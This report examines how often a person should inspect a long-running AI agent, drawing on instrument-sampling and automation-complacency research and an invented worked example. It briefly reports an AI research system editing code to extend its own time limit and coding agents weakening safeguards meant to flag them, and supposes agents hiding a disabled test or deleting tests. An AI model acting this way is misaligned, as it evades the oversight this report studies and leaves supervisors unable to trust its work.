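# How often a person should inspect a long-running AI agent

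## The question, the terms and a worked example

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by using software tools. It can run code, edit files, search the web or send messages, whereas a plain chatbot only replies. A long-running agent works for hours or days after a single instruction, usually while the person who gave the instruction is busy or asleep. That person has to check the agent's work at some point. The questions are when to check, how much to read, and what a check is likely to catch.

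The problem predates AI. Pilots scanning their instruments, operators running a chemical plant and auditors sampling a company's invoices all have more in front of them than they can attend to, and much of the usable theory comes from research on them. But Passi and Singh point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that an agent's users delegate the judgment about how to do a task as well as the task itself. Unlike a pump or an autopilot, an agent therefore often has no fixed procedure to check its work against.

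### How long agents run

At the start of 2026, agents usually worked unattended for only very short stretches. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one stretch in a thousand exceeds, was just over 45 minutes in early January, nearly double its level the previous autumn.

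Some runs in late 2026 lasted much longer. Claude Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (rewrite it so that a computer can check every line), according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Cette IA a créé un tout nouveau système d’exploitation en 8 jours* (Rakt, 2026) reported that the same release produced an operating system over eight days. Developers outside the labs now leave agents working overnight. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a run of 14.6 hours that added 11 features to a phone app, and rulestack (2026), in *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, described an agent that ran for 23 hours on a single prompt. People write up their most striking runs, so these cases show what agents can do but are weak evidence about the typical session.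 The January figures cover ordinary use, but only of one product and of models that Anthropic has since replaced.

An agent's run length is easy to confuse with the estimated time a person would need for the same task, since both are given in hours. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of "four-to-eight-hour" research tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 13% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Those hours are estimates of human time, as are the time horizons that the evaluation group METR publishes. The agent itself may finish much sooner or run all night.

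### What a trajectory contains

An ordinary program called the harness sends the model the goal and the record of what has happened so far. The model writes some reasoning and names an action, such as running the tests. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Some runs make thousands of these calls, according to Osmani's *Long-running Agents*.

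The trajectory is the full record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results from this loop, in order. A step is one action and its result, such as a command and its output.

Reading the trajectory can reveal problems that don't show in the finished work. Passi and Singh describe a case involving The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Users could limit how long an experiment was allowed to run. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it, when it should have made the experiment faster. That edit appears in the trajectory but might not be evident from a table of final results.

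A person couldn't read all of it, though. The 23-hour run that rulestack described used 3.57 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Much of such a total is normally old text that the harness sends back to the model at each call. But even if only one token in a thousand was new, the new text would come to about 2.7 million words, which would take nearly 180 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

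Attention is just as scarce across a whole organization. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the agents in OpenAI's research organization worked 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. If the researchers had dropped everything else and each watched one agent in real time, they would have seen less than a third of what the agents did. Passi and Singh observe that agents would lose much of their practical value if people had to review every action. A person therefore reads only part of a trajectory, and coverage is the share of its steps that the person reads.

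### Approvals, looks, audits and monitors

"Oversight" is a loose word for several activities that cost different amounts and fail in different ways.

An approval prompt is an agent's request for a person to allow one action before the agent carries it out. When Anthropic published its measurements in February, Claude Code's default settings required approval for each action. Approval is the only human check during a run that comes before any damage, so it suits irreversible actions. These appear to be rare. Anthropic had a model classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 960 steps would contain about eight irreversible actions, but requiring approval for every step would keep the person at the keyboard all day.

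A look is a single inspection by a person of the trajectory or the state of the work. A look during a run can't prevent the error it finds, but it can stop the agent from building on that error for another three hours. A checkpoint is a fixed point in the task where the agent stops for a look, for example after the plan and before any code.

An audit takes place after the run is over. The person reconstructs what happened and decides whether to accept the result. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes this practice. Five times a day, an unattended machine starts a coding session on eight software projects and submits its changes. Holloran reviews and merges them before the next session continues from there. Whether such a review is an audit or a look depends on what counts as the run. Holloran audits each session, but if the run is the whole five months,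 the same reviews are looks, because each one can correct the course of later sessions.

An automated monitor is software, often another model, that checks each step and can block it or alert a person. It can cover an entire run for less than a human reader would cost, but it may still miss problems. In the overnight run that Blahunka timed, two models reviewed each finished feature instead of each step. They raised 127 problems, of which about 36 were real bugs and 56 were small points of style. An agent may also be able to gain access to its monitor. An OpenAI incident report of October 20, which EconoTimes summarized, described two internal coding agents that weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

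This report mainly covers checks a person makes during a run and audits afterward. It discusses approval prompts and automated monitors where they change how often a person needs to look. Passi and Singh divide the subject differently. They call what a person does during a run "real-time monitoring", and they add "steering" for the instructions, limits and permissions the person sets before the run begins.

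### What a schedule depends on

The interval, T, is the time or number of steps between one inspection and the next. The right interval depends on several quantities, and people who disagree about supervision often assume different values for one of them.

How often a person should inspect an agent depends partly on how fast its work changes. An agent applying the same small edit to 400 files will look much the same an hour later, while one hunting for the cause of a crash may have changed its theory four times. Engineers measure how fast a signal changes by its bandwidth, the highest frequency at which it varies. The first formal models of how often people should check an instrument started from bandwidth.

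The hazard rate, λ, measures errors rather than changes. It is the chance per unit of time that a first serious error occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A high hazard rate is a reason to inspect often only if the errors get worse with time. The loss rate, L, is the damage or rework that builds up for each hour an error goes unnoticed. If an agent misreads a requirement and designs a database around the mistake, every later hour adds code that somebody has to undo. A typing error in a comment has a loss rate near zero. The loss rate doesn't describe irreversible actions well, because all the damage may occur in the first second, and no inspection schedule can undo it.

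The person weighs these against c, the time one look takes them, including the interruption. Opening the trajectory takes a moment. Working out what the agent is attempting takes longer, and so does getting back to what they were doing before.

Finally, the detection probability, d, is the chance that a look reveals an error that is present. Together with the interval, it determines the detection delay, which is the time between an error and the look that reveals it. The delay can never exceed one interval if every look is certain to reveal the error, but if half the looks fail to, errors will often survive two or three looks.

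### Hours, steps or money

The amount of work an agent does in an hour can vary widely. In Blahunka's overnight run, the model was working for only 26% of the time. Interface tests and checks in a simulated phone took up two thirds of the night. A single run of the full test suite, which counts as one step, took between 6 and 15 minutes. The shortest feature took 29 minutes and the longest took 241. By those timings, a person who checked every two hours would have found two newly finished features at the sixth hour and none at the tenth.

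Counting steps leaves out the time an agent spends waiting. Progress looks different again when measured by money spent. Mangus (2026), in *Your coding agent budget pays for context, not code*, reported that about half the spending on a sample of real engineering tasks went on planning and gathering context before the agent wrote any code. Dosu, the company behind that measurement, sells software for agents and so has an interest in the result. If the figure is roughly right, a person who inspects the agent when half the budget is spent may find a plan but no code.

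The right unit depends on the source of the trouble. Errors come mostly from decisions, so the hazard probably depends more on steps than on hours. An agent waiting 15 minutes for a test suite, for example, has little chance to go wrong. But damage can grow with time whether the agent is busy or idle, as when a wrong price on a live website loses money every hour. When the main worry is the cost of running the agent, as when it is stuck in a loop, a spending limit is a more direct trigger.

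### An invented eight-hour run

The following example, with invented round figures, lets us compare the models on the same numbers. A person gives a coding agent a task at the start of the working day, and the agent works on it for eight hours at a steady two steps a minute.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | | 8 hours, or 960 steps |
| Hazard rate | λ | 0.2 serious errors an hour |
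| Cost of a look | c | 5 minutes |
| Loss rate | L | 60 minutes of rework for each hour an error goes unnoticed |
| Detection probability | d | 1 in the simplest models, lower in realistic ones |
| Interval | T | the person's choice |

The steady pace is a simplification, since real agents work unevenly. It makes hours and steps interchangeable, so a hazard of 0.2 an hour is the same as one serious error in 600 steps.

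If the hazard stays constant, the chance of getting through t hours without a serious error is e^(−λt). For one hour that is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. For the whole run it is e^(−1.6), or about 20%. About four runs in five will therefore contain at least one serious error, even though any given hour will probably pass without one.

Suppose the person doesn't check the agent until the eight-hour run ends. The expected error-free time is (1 − e^(−1.6)) / 0.2, or almost exactly four hours. The agent therefore spends an average of four hours building on a mistake. At 60 minutes of rework per hour, the expected loss is also four hours. This average includes the fifth of runs that have no error.

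Now suppose the person looks every ten minutes. They catch any error within ten minutes, so little work has to be redone. But 48 looks at five minutes each also add up to four hours, and the person spends that time in every run, whether or not the agent makes an error. Both schedules take a lot of time, and a better interval lies somewhere between ten minutes and eight hours.

The comparison treats a minute of rework as equal to a minute of the person's time. That is fair if the person has to fix the work by hand. If the agent can redo the work alone overnight, an hour of rework may require only a few minutes of the person's time and some money, so L falls and there is less reason to inspect often.

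## How fast the agent's state changes

An obvious rule is to check things more often when they change faster. Communication engineers have an exact version of this rule for signals, and in the 1950s the psychologist John Senders used it to predict how often people look at dials. His main finding has held up, but only part of it applies to agents.

### The sampling theorem

A signal that varies over time can be described as a sum of sine waves of different frequencies. Its bandwidth, W, is the highest of those frequencies. Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, proved that if a signal contains no frequency above W cycles a second, samples taken every 1/(2W) seconds, or 2W times a second, determine it completely, including its values between samples. Shannon called this common knowledge among communication engineers. He named the interval of 1/(2W) seconds after Harry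 Nyquist, who had pointed out its importance for telegraphy, and the result is now usually called the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem.

Intuitively, such a signal can't reach a substantially new value in less than half a cycle of its highest frequency, or 1/(2W) seconds. The proof uses the signal's spectrum, which describes how much of each frequency the signal contains. The spectrum is zero outside the band from −W to W, so a Fourier series can represent it inside the band, and the coefficients of that series are the sampled values, up to a constant factor. The samples therefore determine the spectrum, which determines the signal. The signal can be rebuilt as a sum of pulses of the form sin(πx)/(πx), one centered on each sample and scaled to its value, where x is the distance from that sample in sampling intervals. Each pulse is zero at all the other sample points, so the sum passes through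 every sample exactly.

Suppose a pointer swings back and forth once every ten seconds, so that W is 0.1 cycles a second. Someone who looks every ten seconds sees it in the same place each time and may conclude that it isn't moving. Someone who looks every nine seconds catches it a tenth of a cycle earlier on each look, and the readings trace out a slow swing lasting 90 seconds that doesn't exist. To get the true motion, a person needs a look about every five seconds. (For a pure sine wave the gap has to be slightly shorter than that, because looks exactly five seconds apart could all catch the pointer passing through the middle.)

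Shannon noted that if each sample gives the signal's rate of change as well as its value, half as many samples are enough, which lowers the required rate from 2W to W. The person who looks at the pointer every ten seconds would no longer think it was still, because each look would show it moving.

If the state of the agent in the eight-hour example were a signal that completed one cycle every two hours, the person would have to inspect it every hour, for a total of eight inspections and 40 minutes. If each inspection also showed which way the work was heading and how fast, the total time would halve to 20 minutes. However, an agent's state may not behave like such a signal.

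### Senders's dials

Senders reasoned that a person watching several instruments has to sample them, because the eyes can point at only one at a time. An ideal observer would look at each instrument 2W times a second, where W is the bandwidth of its pointer.

He tested this with five undergraduates and four dials, whose bandwidths ran from 0.08 to 0.64 cycles a second. The students pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a set value, and they did this for an hour a day for 30 days while a camera filmed their eyes. As Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, recount, the number of looks per second at a dial closely followed a straight line:

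glance rate = 0.05 + 2.44W

The correlation was 0.98, and the slope was not far from the predicted 2.

The next experiments used five high school students and six dials, two of them slower than any in the first study. The relationship was again almost perfectly straight, with a correlation of 0.99, but the line was much flatter:

glance rate = 0.18 + 0.61W

The table compares that line with the two theoretical rates, all converted to looks per minute.

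| Bandwidth of the dial (cycles a second) | 2W rule | W rule | Senders's six-dial line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| 0.05 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 12.6 |
| 0.12 | 14.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 |
| 0.20 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 18.1 |
| 0.32 | 38.4 | 19.2 | 22.5 |
| 0.48 | 57.6 | 28.8 | 28.4 |

By the 2W rule, the students looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as necessary and at the fastest only half as often as necessary. If they were reading the pointers' speeds as well as their positions, the W rule applies instead. By that rule, they looked at the fastest dial almost exactly as often as necessary, and their excess looking at the slow dials was even greater.

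The two slopes may not measure quite the same thing. When a person looks at a dial and then decides to look at it again, the camera records one long look. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) adjusted for these hidden repeats, which raised the slope in one six-dial experiment to 1.34. The slope of 0.61 appears to be unadjusted. The 2.44 slope is probably adjusted, because the four-dial line implies a total of about 3.1 looks a second across the dials, and Senders and colleagues put the most a person can manage at 2.5. With both slopes adjusted, the drop between the experiments may have been from 2.44 to something like 1.34, which is still well below 2.

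Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial study with 86 university students and an eye tracker that took 2,000 readings a second. Senders had used film at 12 frames a second. Each student watched seven 90-second videos and pressed the spacebar whenever a pointer crossed its threshold. The slope was 0.61 in the first video a student saw and 0.68 in the last, with an intercept of about 0.20 throughout. These values closely match the earlier result, which was based on five people at a time.

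Even with all this looking, the students pressed the spacebar within half a second of only 48% of crossings in their first video and 51% in their last. They did worst on the slowest dial, catching 31% of its crossings, although they looked at it far more often than either rule required.

### Why the line is too flat

One explanation is forgetting. By the 2W rule, a person should look at the slowest dial about once every 17 seconds, but by then they may have forgotten where the pointer was. Senders and colleagues argued that a person grows less certain about a dial both because the pointer moves and because they forget the last reading, and that they need to look again when the combined uncertainty gets too high. Forgetting adds a roughly fixed number of looks to every dial, however slow, which leaves fewer looks for the fast ones.

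Speed is also easier to see on a fast pointer. A brief look at a slow one may show no movement, so the W rule helps the person only on the faster dials.

Senders and colleagues suspected that the signals had also affected the slope. They had made the signals by adding sine waves, so the pointers' movements were partly predictable. When they switched to filtered random noise, students from the earlier experiments called the new signals "much harder" to monitor. The slope moved closer to 2, but that result used data from only two students.

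The six dials had a combined bandwidth of 1.20 cycles a second, close to the maximum of 1.25 for a person who can make 2.5 looks a second, so overload could also have affected how people sampled them. But in *The effect of secondary task load on visual sampling behaviour*, Donk gave people a fast or slow instrument to monitor together with a difficult tracking task, an easy one or none, and the extra load generally made no difference to how they sampled. Donk concluded that people weren't adopting a strategy to cope with overload.

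In the replication, the slope depended on how the dials were arranged. It was 1.00 when the two fastest dials sat in the middle of the display and 0.44 in the layout that required the most eye movement. Even the small effort of moving their eyes changed where people looked, and inspecting an agent's trajectory takes far more effort.

### Periodic and conditional sampling

The 2W rule describes periodic sampling, in which the interval between looks depends only on the bandwidth. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) describes two alternatives that Senders also developed. In the random constrained model, the person chooses the next instrument at random but is more likely to choose one whose readings change faster. In the conditional model, what the person saw last time affects when they look again.

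The conditional model fits the task better. Senders and colleagues conceded in 1966 that people who watch for a crossed limit are "check-reading", or judging only whether the value is acceptable, rather than reconstructing a signal. They also explained why the original theory had still done so well. All the signals had about the same average size and the same limit, so a fast dial behaved like a slow one played at higher speed. If one dial runs at twice the speed of another, its pointer takes half as long to reach the limit, and any sensible rule will require twice as many looks. Any such rule would therefore have produced the straight line, so the line didn't prove that people follow the sampling theorem.

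Their conditional model works as follows. Let y be the last reading, measured from the signal's average, let σ be the signal's standard deviation and let B be the limit. The autocorrelation, ρ(T), measures how closely the signal's value now is related to its value T later. It starts at 1 and falls toward zero. The best forecast after an interval T is ρ(T)·y, and the spread of possible values around the forecast is σ√(1 − ρ(T)²). The person should look again when the forecast plus a safety margin reaches the limit:

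ρ(T)·y + nσ√(1 − ρ(T)²) = B

The number n reflects how much risk the person accepts, and is about 2.33 for a 1% chance of being over the limit.

Suppose the limit is two standard deviations above the average, and the autocorrelation decays exponentially, falling to 37% after three hours. If the last reading was average, the person can wait about two hours before looking again. If it was halfway to the limit, they should look again after about 24 minutes, and if it was at the limit, they should look again immediately. A periodic rule would give the same interval in all three cases, because the signal's bandwidth is the same.

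Senders couldn't test this properly because his equipment didn't record the pointers and the eyes together, but Eisma and colleagues recorded both. Students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more at fast-moving pointers, regardless of direction. When the pointer of a normally slow dial moved unusually fast, they looked at it about as much as at the pointer of a fast dial.

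The students had practiced for only 20 seconds, on a single dial, yet they behaved much like Senders's students after ten hours of training. They can hardly have learned the bandwidths in that time. Eisma and colleagues think the students noticed movement in their peripheral vision, and suggested blocking it in future experiments. A person supervising an agent usually can't see such movement, because the trajectory is in a closed window.

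In one of the 1966 experiments, the fastest dial went dead during one student's recording. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and not once in the tenth. That was reasonable for a broken dial, but someone who sees "running tests" at every look for an hour may lose interest in the same way, even though the agent can still act. This was one person's response to an accidental failure, so it only suggests the risk.

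### Does an agent have a bandwidth?

For the sampling theorem to set a schedule for an agent, several things would have to be true.

Bandwidth is a property of a signal, meaning a number that varies over time, but an agent's state is a collection of files, a plan, some running programs and whatever the agent has changed elsewhere. A person can extract numbers from that state, such as the count of failing tests or the size of the codebase, but each has its own bandwidth. The count of failing tests might change every few minutes while the overall design stays the same all day. Someone therefore has to choose what to measure before the agent's bandwidth means much.

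That number would also need a highest frequency, W. A pointer has mass and can't jump, but an agent's work changes in jumps, one step at a time. A sudden jump contains waves of every frequency, so strictly speaking no finite W exists. The theorem can still be applied if the work is treated as a sequence of steps. At two steps a minute, the sequence can complete at most one full cycle a minute, so W is at most one cycle a minute and 2W is at most two looks a minute. That means inspecting every step, which gives the person no new information about how often to look.

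An agent's progress, averaged over an hour, changes slowly enough that a person could follow it with occasional checks. Averaging works well enough for gradual trends, such as a codebase becoming more tangled, but it hides single bad steps, which are often what the person is worried about.

A supervisor doesn't need to reconstruct what happened between inspections, because the agent's trajectory already contains it. Someone who first looks at the fourth hour can scroll back to the first. The sampling theorem is about recovering what happened between readings of something like a dial, which keeps no history, so a reading that nobody takes is lost. For an agent, the drawback of a long interval is that the person finds out late and has more to read.

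The time between inspections matters most for changes that the agent later reverses. If an agent switches off a failing test at 10:10 and restores it at 10:50, a person who inspects only the files at 10:00 and 11:00 will see nothing wrong. Inspecting the files more often would help. Searching the trajectory for edits to tests would also help, with much less effort.

The supervisor mostly wants to know whether the work has crossed a limit. Senders and colleagues described this kind of check-reading for dials with marked limits. An agent's supervisor, however, may discover what they consider unacceptable only when they see it, as Passi and Singh's argument about delegated judgment implies.

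A fixed bandwidth also assumes that the signal behaves the same way throughout, which is doubtful even for aircraft instruments. Clement, Graham and Best (1967) compared eye-movement records of pilots, made between 1949 and 1954, with calculated bandwidths for each instrument. In straight and level flight, pilots looked at the artificial horizon at about three to four times its bandwidth and at the airspeed indicator at only one to two times. On a landing approach with the standard panel, they looked at the airspeed indicator more than twice as often as in level flight, though with a rearranged panel the rate barely changed. Clement and colleagues found no single relationship between bandwidth and how often pilots looked, and this seems to be partly because what a pilot needs from an instrument depends on the maneuver. An agent that moves from planning to coding to testing goes through shifts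 at least as large as those between maneuvers.

There is therefore no special reason to use the factor of two for agents. The proportional relationship is better supported. If two tasks differ only in that one changes twice as fast, the faster one needs about twice as many looks. The conditional rule also applies to agents, since it needs only a forecast and a limit. Under that rule, someone who finds an agent struggling should come back sooner than someone who finds it doing well.

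### Measuring change in practice

To apply these ideas, a person needs a measurable stand-in for bandwidth. The following are easy to compute from a trajectory, but the dial experiments don't show that using any of them improves supervision.

The simplest measure is how often the plan changes. Many agents keep a list of tasks or state what they believe the problem is, and software can count how often they revise either one. Switching from one theory to another and back is one cycle, so an agent that changes its theory four times an hour goes through about two cycles an hour, and under the 2W rule, a person would look four times an hour. As a rough guide, a person would look about once per change of plan. In the eight-hour example, an agent that changed its plan every 40 minutes would get 12 looks, which would take an hour of the person's time. One that changed its plan every four hours would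 get two looks, which would take ten minutes. The count is reliable only if the agent reports its plan accurately, and an agent that confidently follows one wrong idea all day will score as very stable.

Another option is to measure how quickly the work diverges from its earlier state. Software saves a snapshot every ten minutes, compares snapshots that are ten minutes apart, then 20, then 30, and averages the similarity at each gap. These averages serve as the autocorrelation, and the gap at which they fall to 37% gives a rough time scale for change. The share of old lines that survive will stay near 100% if the agent writes thousands of new lines in new files, so a better measure of similarity is the share of the current work that already existed at the last inspection. This measure can still mislead, because renaming a variable in 400 files lowers it sharply while producing almost nothing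 worth reading, and a one-line change to a payment rule barely affects it.

The conditional rule also needs a distance from a limit. Suppose an agent usually has about ten failing tests, with a standard deviation of five, and the person would want to step in at 20. If the count follows the three-hour decay used earlier, then by the same calculation the person can wait two hours after seeing ten failing tests, but only 24 minutes after seeing 15. The formula assumes that the count follows a bell curve, which real test counts may not, and that the agent isn't reducing the count by deleting tests.

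None of these measures includes the loss rate. Under a schedule based on change alone, a person would inspect an agent writing a throwaway script as often as one changing a company's payroll, if both agents revised their plans equally often.

### A command that takes one second

Suppose the agent makes steady progress for about the first three hours and 38 minutes of the eight-hour run, without changing its plan. Then, at step 437, it runs a command that deletes a customer database in one second.

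Taken literally, the sampling theorem requires an impractical number of inspections. If the agent's state can change completely in one second, half a cycle lasts one second, so the person has to look every second. That comes to 28,800 inspections over the run, which would take 2,400 hours at five minutes each. Even a person who looked at the right second would see the database disappear without being able to prevent it.

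The stand-ins do no better. The plan was stable and the files had changed little in the past hour, so both measures would have led to a long interval. So would the conditional rule, because the number of failing tests was far below its limit. These methods forecast the near future from the recent past, which was uneventful. They might have worked only if the agent had written something like "remove the old tables" into its plan well before acting on it, and if the person or some software had been watching for such phrases.

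More frequent inspection can still help after an agent deletes data. If the company overwrites its backups after 24 hours, someone who discovers the loss the same afternoon can still restore the data. Approval prompts and permissions are the right tools for preventing the deletion itself.

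## What prompts people to look

A sampling rule sets out when a person should look, but doesn't explain why they look at one moment and not another. The 2018 replication of Senders's dial experiments suggested that people are prompted partly by movement in their peripheral vision. If so, much of the students' apparent skill depended on having all the dials in view.

### Hiding the other dials

Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested the idea by hiding the dials that people weren't looking at. Thirty-three students did the same six-dial task, each watching seven one-minute videos twice, once with all six dials visible and once with a restricted view. In the restricted view, an eye tracker followed the student's gaze and the screen was plain gray except for a circle around that point, somewhat wider than one dial.

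| Measure | All dials visible | Only the dial under the gaze visible |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of glance rate on bandwidth | 0.47 | 0.095 |
| Threshold crossings detected | 46.8% | 31.1% |
| False presses per minute | 7.0 | 3.5 |

The slopes imply that students looked at the fastest dial about 13 more times a minute than at the slowest when all the dials were visible, but fewer than three more times when the others were hidden. The 2W rule would have required 54 more looks a minute. Even the student who adapted best to the restricted view had a slope of 0.34, below the average for the full view.

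The eye movements suggest the cause. When students could see all the dials, they were more likely to look at one while its pointer was moving fast. This tendency disappeared when their view was restricted. They still spent more time looking at pointers near the threshold, but the effect was weaker. Eisma and colleagues think students who found a pointer near the threshold kept looking at it, which doesn't require peripheral vision.

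The drop in detections may overstate how much less the students noticed. They pressed the spacebar about 36 times a minute in the full view and 22 times in the restricted one. Crossings came roughly once a second, and any press within half a second of a crossing could count as a detection, so some of the extra presses in the full view probably counted by luck.

Beginners may time their looks badly when they supervise an agent in a closed window, but these results don't show whether experienced people would, because the students had almost no practice. They trained for 20 seconds in each condition, and the dials changed places between videos, so students couldn't learn from one video where the busy dial would be in the next. They still learned something in the restricted view, where the slope of viewing time on bandwidth rose by about 60% between the first and last 15 seconds of a video, and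 detections rose from 29% in the first video to 34% in the last. Senders's students had practiced for up to 30 hours, but nobody has yet run the restricted version with people that experienced.

A person who has used the same agent for months has far more practice than these students. But if every task is different, knowing when the last one needed attention may help no more than knowing where the busy dial used to be. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, warned more generally against applying laboratory results directly to real supervision. Laboratory participants usually have little training and a precise goal, whereas plant operators are highly trained, work toward goals they partly have to infer, and largely choose their own strategies. Someone supervising an agent also has vague goals, but may not have as much training as a plant operator.

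### Four influences on attention

Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who studied pilots, developed a model that includes both movement and learning. Its name, SEEV, stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its usual additive form, the pull that a source of information exerts on a person's attention is

pull = s·S − f·F + e·E + v·V

S is salience, or how strongly the source stands out. F is the effort of looking at it. E is expectancy, or how often the person expects to find something new there, and V is the value of knowing it. The lowercase letters are weights. Bandwidth, or how often the source changes, affects expectancy because someone who has often seen a dial change expects it to change again.

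Expectancy and value are good reasons to look. Salience and effort depend mostly on how the information reaches the person, and they can direct attention to the wrong place. For example, a flashing advertisement is highly salient even though it has no value, and a person may overlook a valuable log file because it is in a closed window.

In the invented eight-hour run, suppose the agent misreads a requirement at noon and begins to build on the mistake. Salience is zero because the window is closed. Effort is considerable because a look takes five minutes. Expectancy may be low, particularly if the last three looks found nothing wrong. The value of looking has risen sharply, but the person doesn't know that, so they are no more inclined to look at 12:05 than at 11:55. If they do look at noon, it will probably be because they have a gap between meetings.

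Effort mattered in the 2023 dial experiment, as it had in the 2018 one. When the fastest dials sat in the middle of the screen, students with the restricted view had a slope of 0.29. In the layout that required the most eye movement, the slope was about zero, so they looked at fast and slow dials about equally often. Moray predicted a similar problem in control rooms. Computer displays would save operators from walking around to read instruments, but operators would have to call up each value before seeing it. A person supervising an agent usually has to call up information in the same way.

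In *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*, Wickens, Goh and colleagues tested part of the model on 12 pilots qualified to fly by instruments. The pilots flew a realistic simulator, watched for other aircraft outside and read back messages. They received information about traffic and flight settings by voice, on a display or both ways at once. The display was slightly worse than voice because it drew their eyes into the cockpit, and combining the two did not help. An expected-value model, which combines expectancy and value, accounted for 94% of the variance in where the pilots looked, and for 90% in a second experiment.

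The pilots' looks therefore depended on what they expected and what mattered, while the students' depended heavily on movement. Training is a likely reason, though the tasks also differed in other ways. The pilots' result gives some hope that people can learn to direct their attention well. But their instruments stayed in front of them, and a model of how pilots divide their looks among several places doesn't predict when someone absorbed in other work will open a closed window.

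Eisma and colleagues repeat a design rule from Wickens and a coauthor that the most valuable information should be the most salient. An alert that only announces the end of a run breaks this rule because it draws attention when it is too late to stop the agent from building on a mistake. But the drawback of the cockpit display is a reason to avoid a constantly moving progress panel, which could distract a person from their own work all day.

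### The dispute over complacency

People who expect to find nothing wrong may stop looking. Aviation researchers call this complacency when the expectation is unjustified.

In a laboratory study reported in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), twenty-four adults did three jobs at once on a simulated flight display. They kept a target centered with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks and supervised four gauges that a computer also monitored. When a gauge drifted out of range, the computer usually turned on a red warning light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the shifted pointer and press a key.

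Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For one group, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 faults per block (87.5%) for half of the group and nine (56.25%) for the other half. For a second group, its reliability alternated between those two levels from block to block.

From the second block on, the group with changing reliability caught significantly more of the faults that the computer missed. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The experimenters switched off the automation for the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment, and the constant group improved but still didn't catch up. Whether the constant rate was 87.5% or 56.25% made no significant difference, which surprised the experimenters. People seem to have watched less because the automation's reliability was constant, even when it was low.

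Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that the problem disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch. These participants detected failures very efficiently at every level of reliability. Competing work therefore seems to be part of the cause, and people normally give tasks to agents to free themselves for other work.

The complexity of the automated task may also matter. In another experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people handed one of the three jobs to the computer for ten minutes at a time and later reported any odd behavior they had noticed. They reported 50% of the deviations in the joystick task and 40% of those in the gauges, but only 25% of those in fuel management, the most complex job. These differences are only suggestive because each job was tested with just six people.

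Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to calling any of this complacency. The word implies that a person looks too rarely, and nobody can show that without first working out how often the person should look. Missed failures don't prove it, because even a person who divides their attention perfectly among several jobs will miss some.

The gauge experiment supports this objection. To be sure of catching every ten-second fault, a person has to look at least every ten seconds, or 60 times a block. In the 87.5% condition, those 60 looks would catch only two faults that the computer had missed, and the person would do worse at the joystick and fuel tasks. The experimenters had told people to focus on those two tasks, but had also warned them that the automation could fail and that they had to catch what it missed. Someone who looked every 20 seconds and caught half the missed faults could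 have been following those instructions sensibly.

But the objection doesn't explain why the two groups differed, since they had the same instructions and the computer was equally reliable for both on average. If the constant group had been looking at the right rate, the other group's extra vigilance should have worsened its control of the target or the fuel. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant effect of that kind, although a small one could have gone undetected among 24 people. They also measured how often people detected faults, not how often they looked, so some people in the constant group may have looked at the gauges without registering the fault.

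*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard. Its model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best strategy was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was. When applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation used a strategy with a higher penalty than others did, but that their monitoring grew more efficient with time. This improvement is hard to reconcile with complacency, which should get worse as trust builds.

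Agents can be much more reliable than the automation in these experiments. In the eight-hour example, only one step in 600 contains a serious error, so 99.8% of steps have none. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency would still matter at 99% reliability or more, but they didn't test it. Passi and Singh likewise argue that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people relax, but they don't measure the effect either.

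Moray and Inagaki's objection is also harder to answer for agents than for gauges, because few people know the hazard rate or loss rate of the work they delegate. The invented run specifies both, so we can calculate that someone who never looks will lose four hours on average, and call that too little supervision. Without those rates, the claim that people check their agents too rarely is a guess, though it may well be right.

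### Approvals and interruptions

Agent companies can see from their logs when users approve an action or stop the agent. Anthropic used such records to compare Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission, in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

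Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

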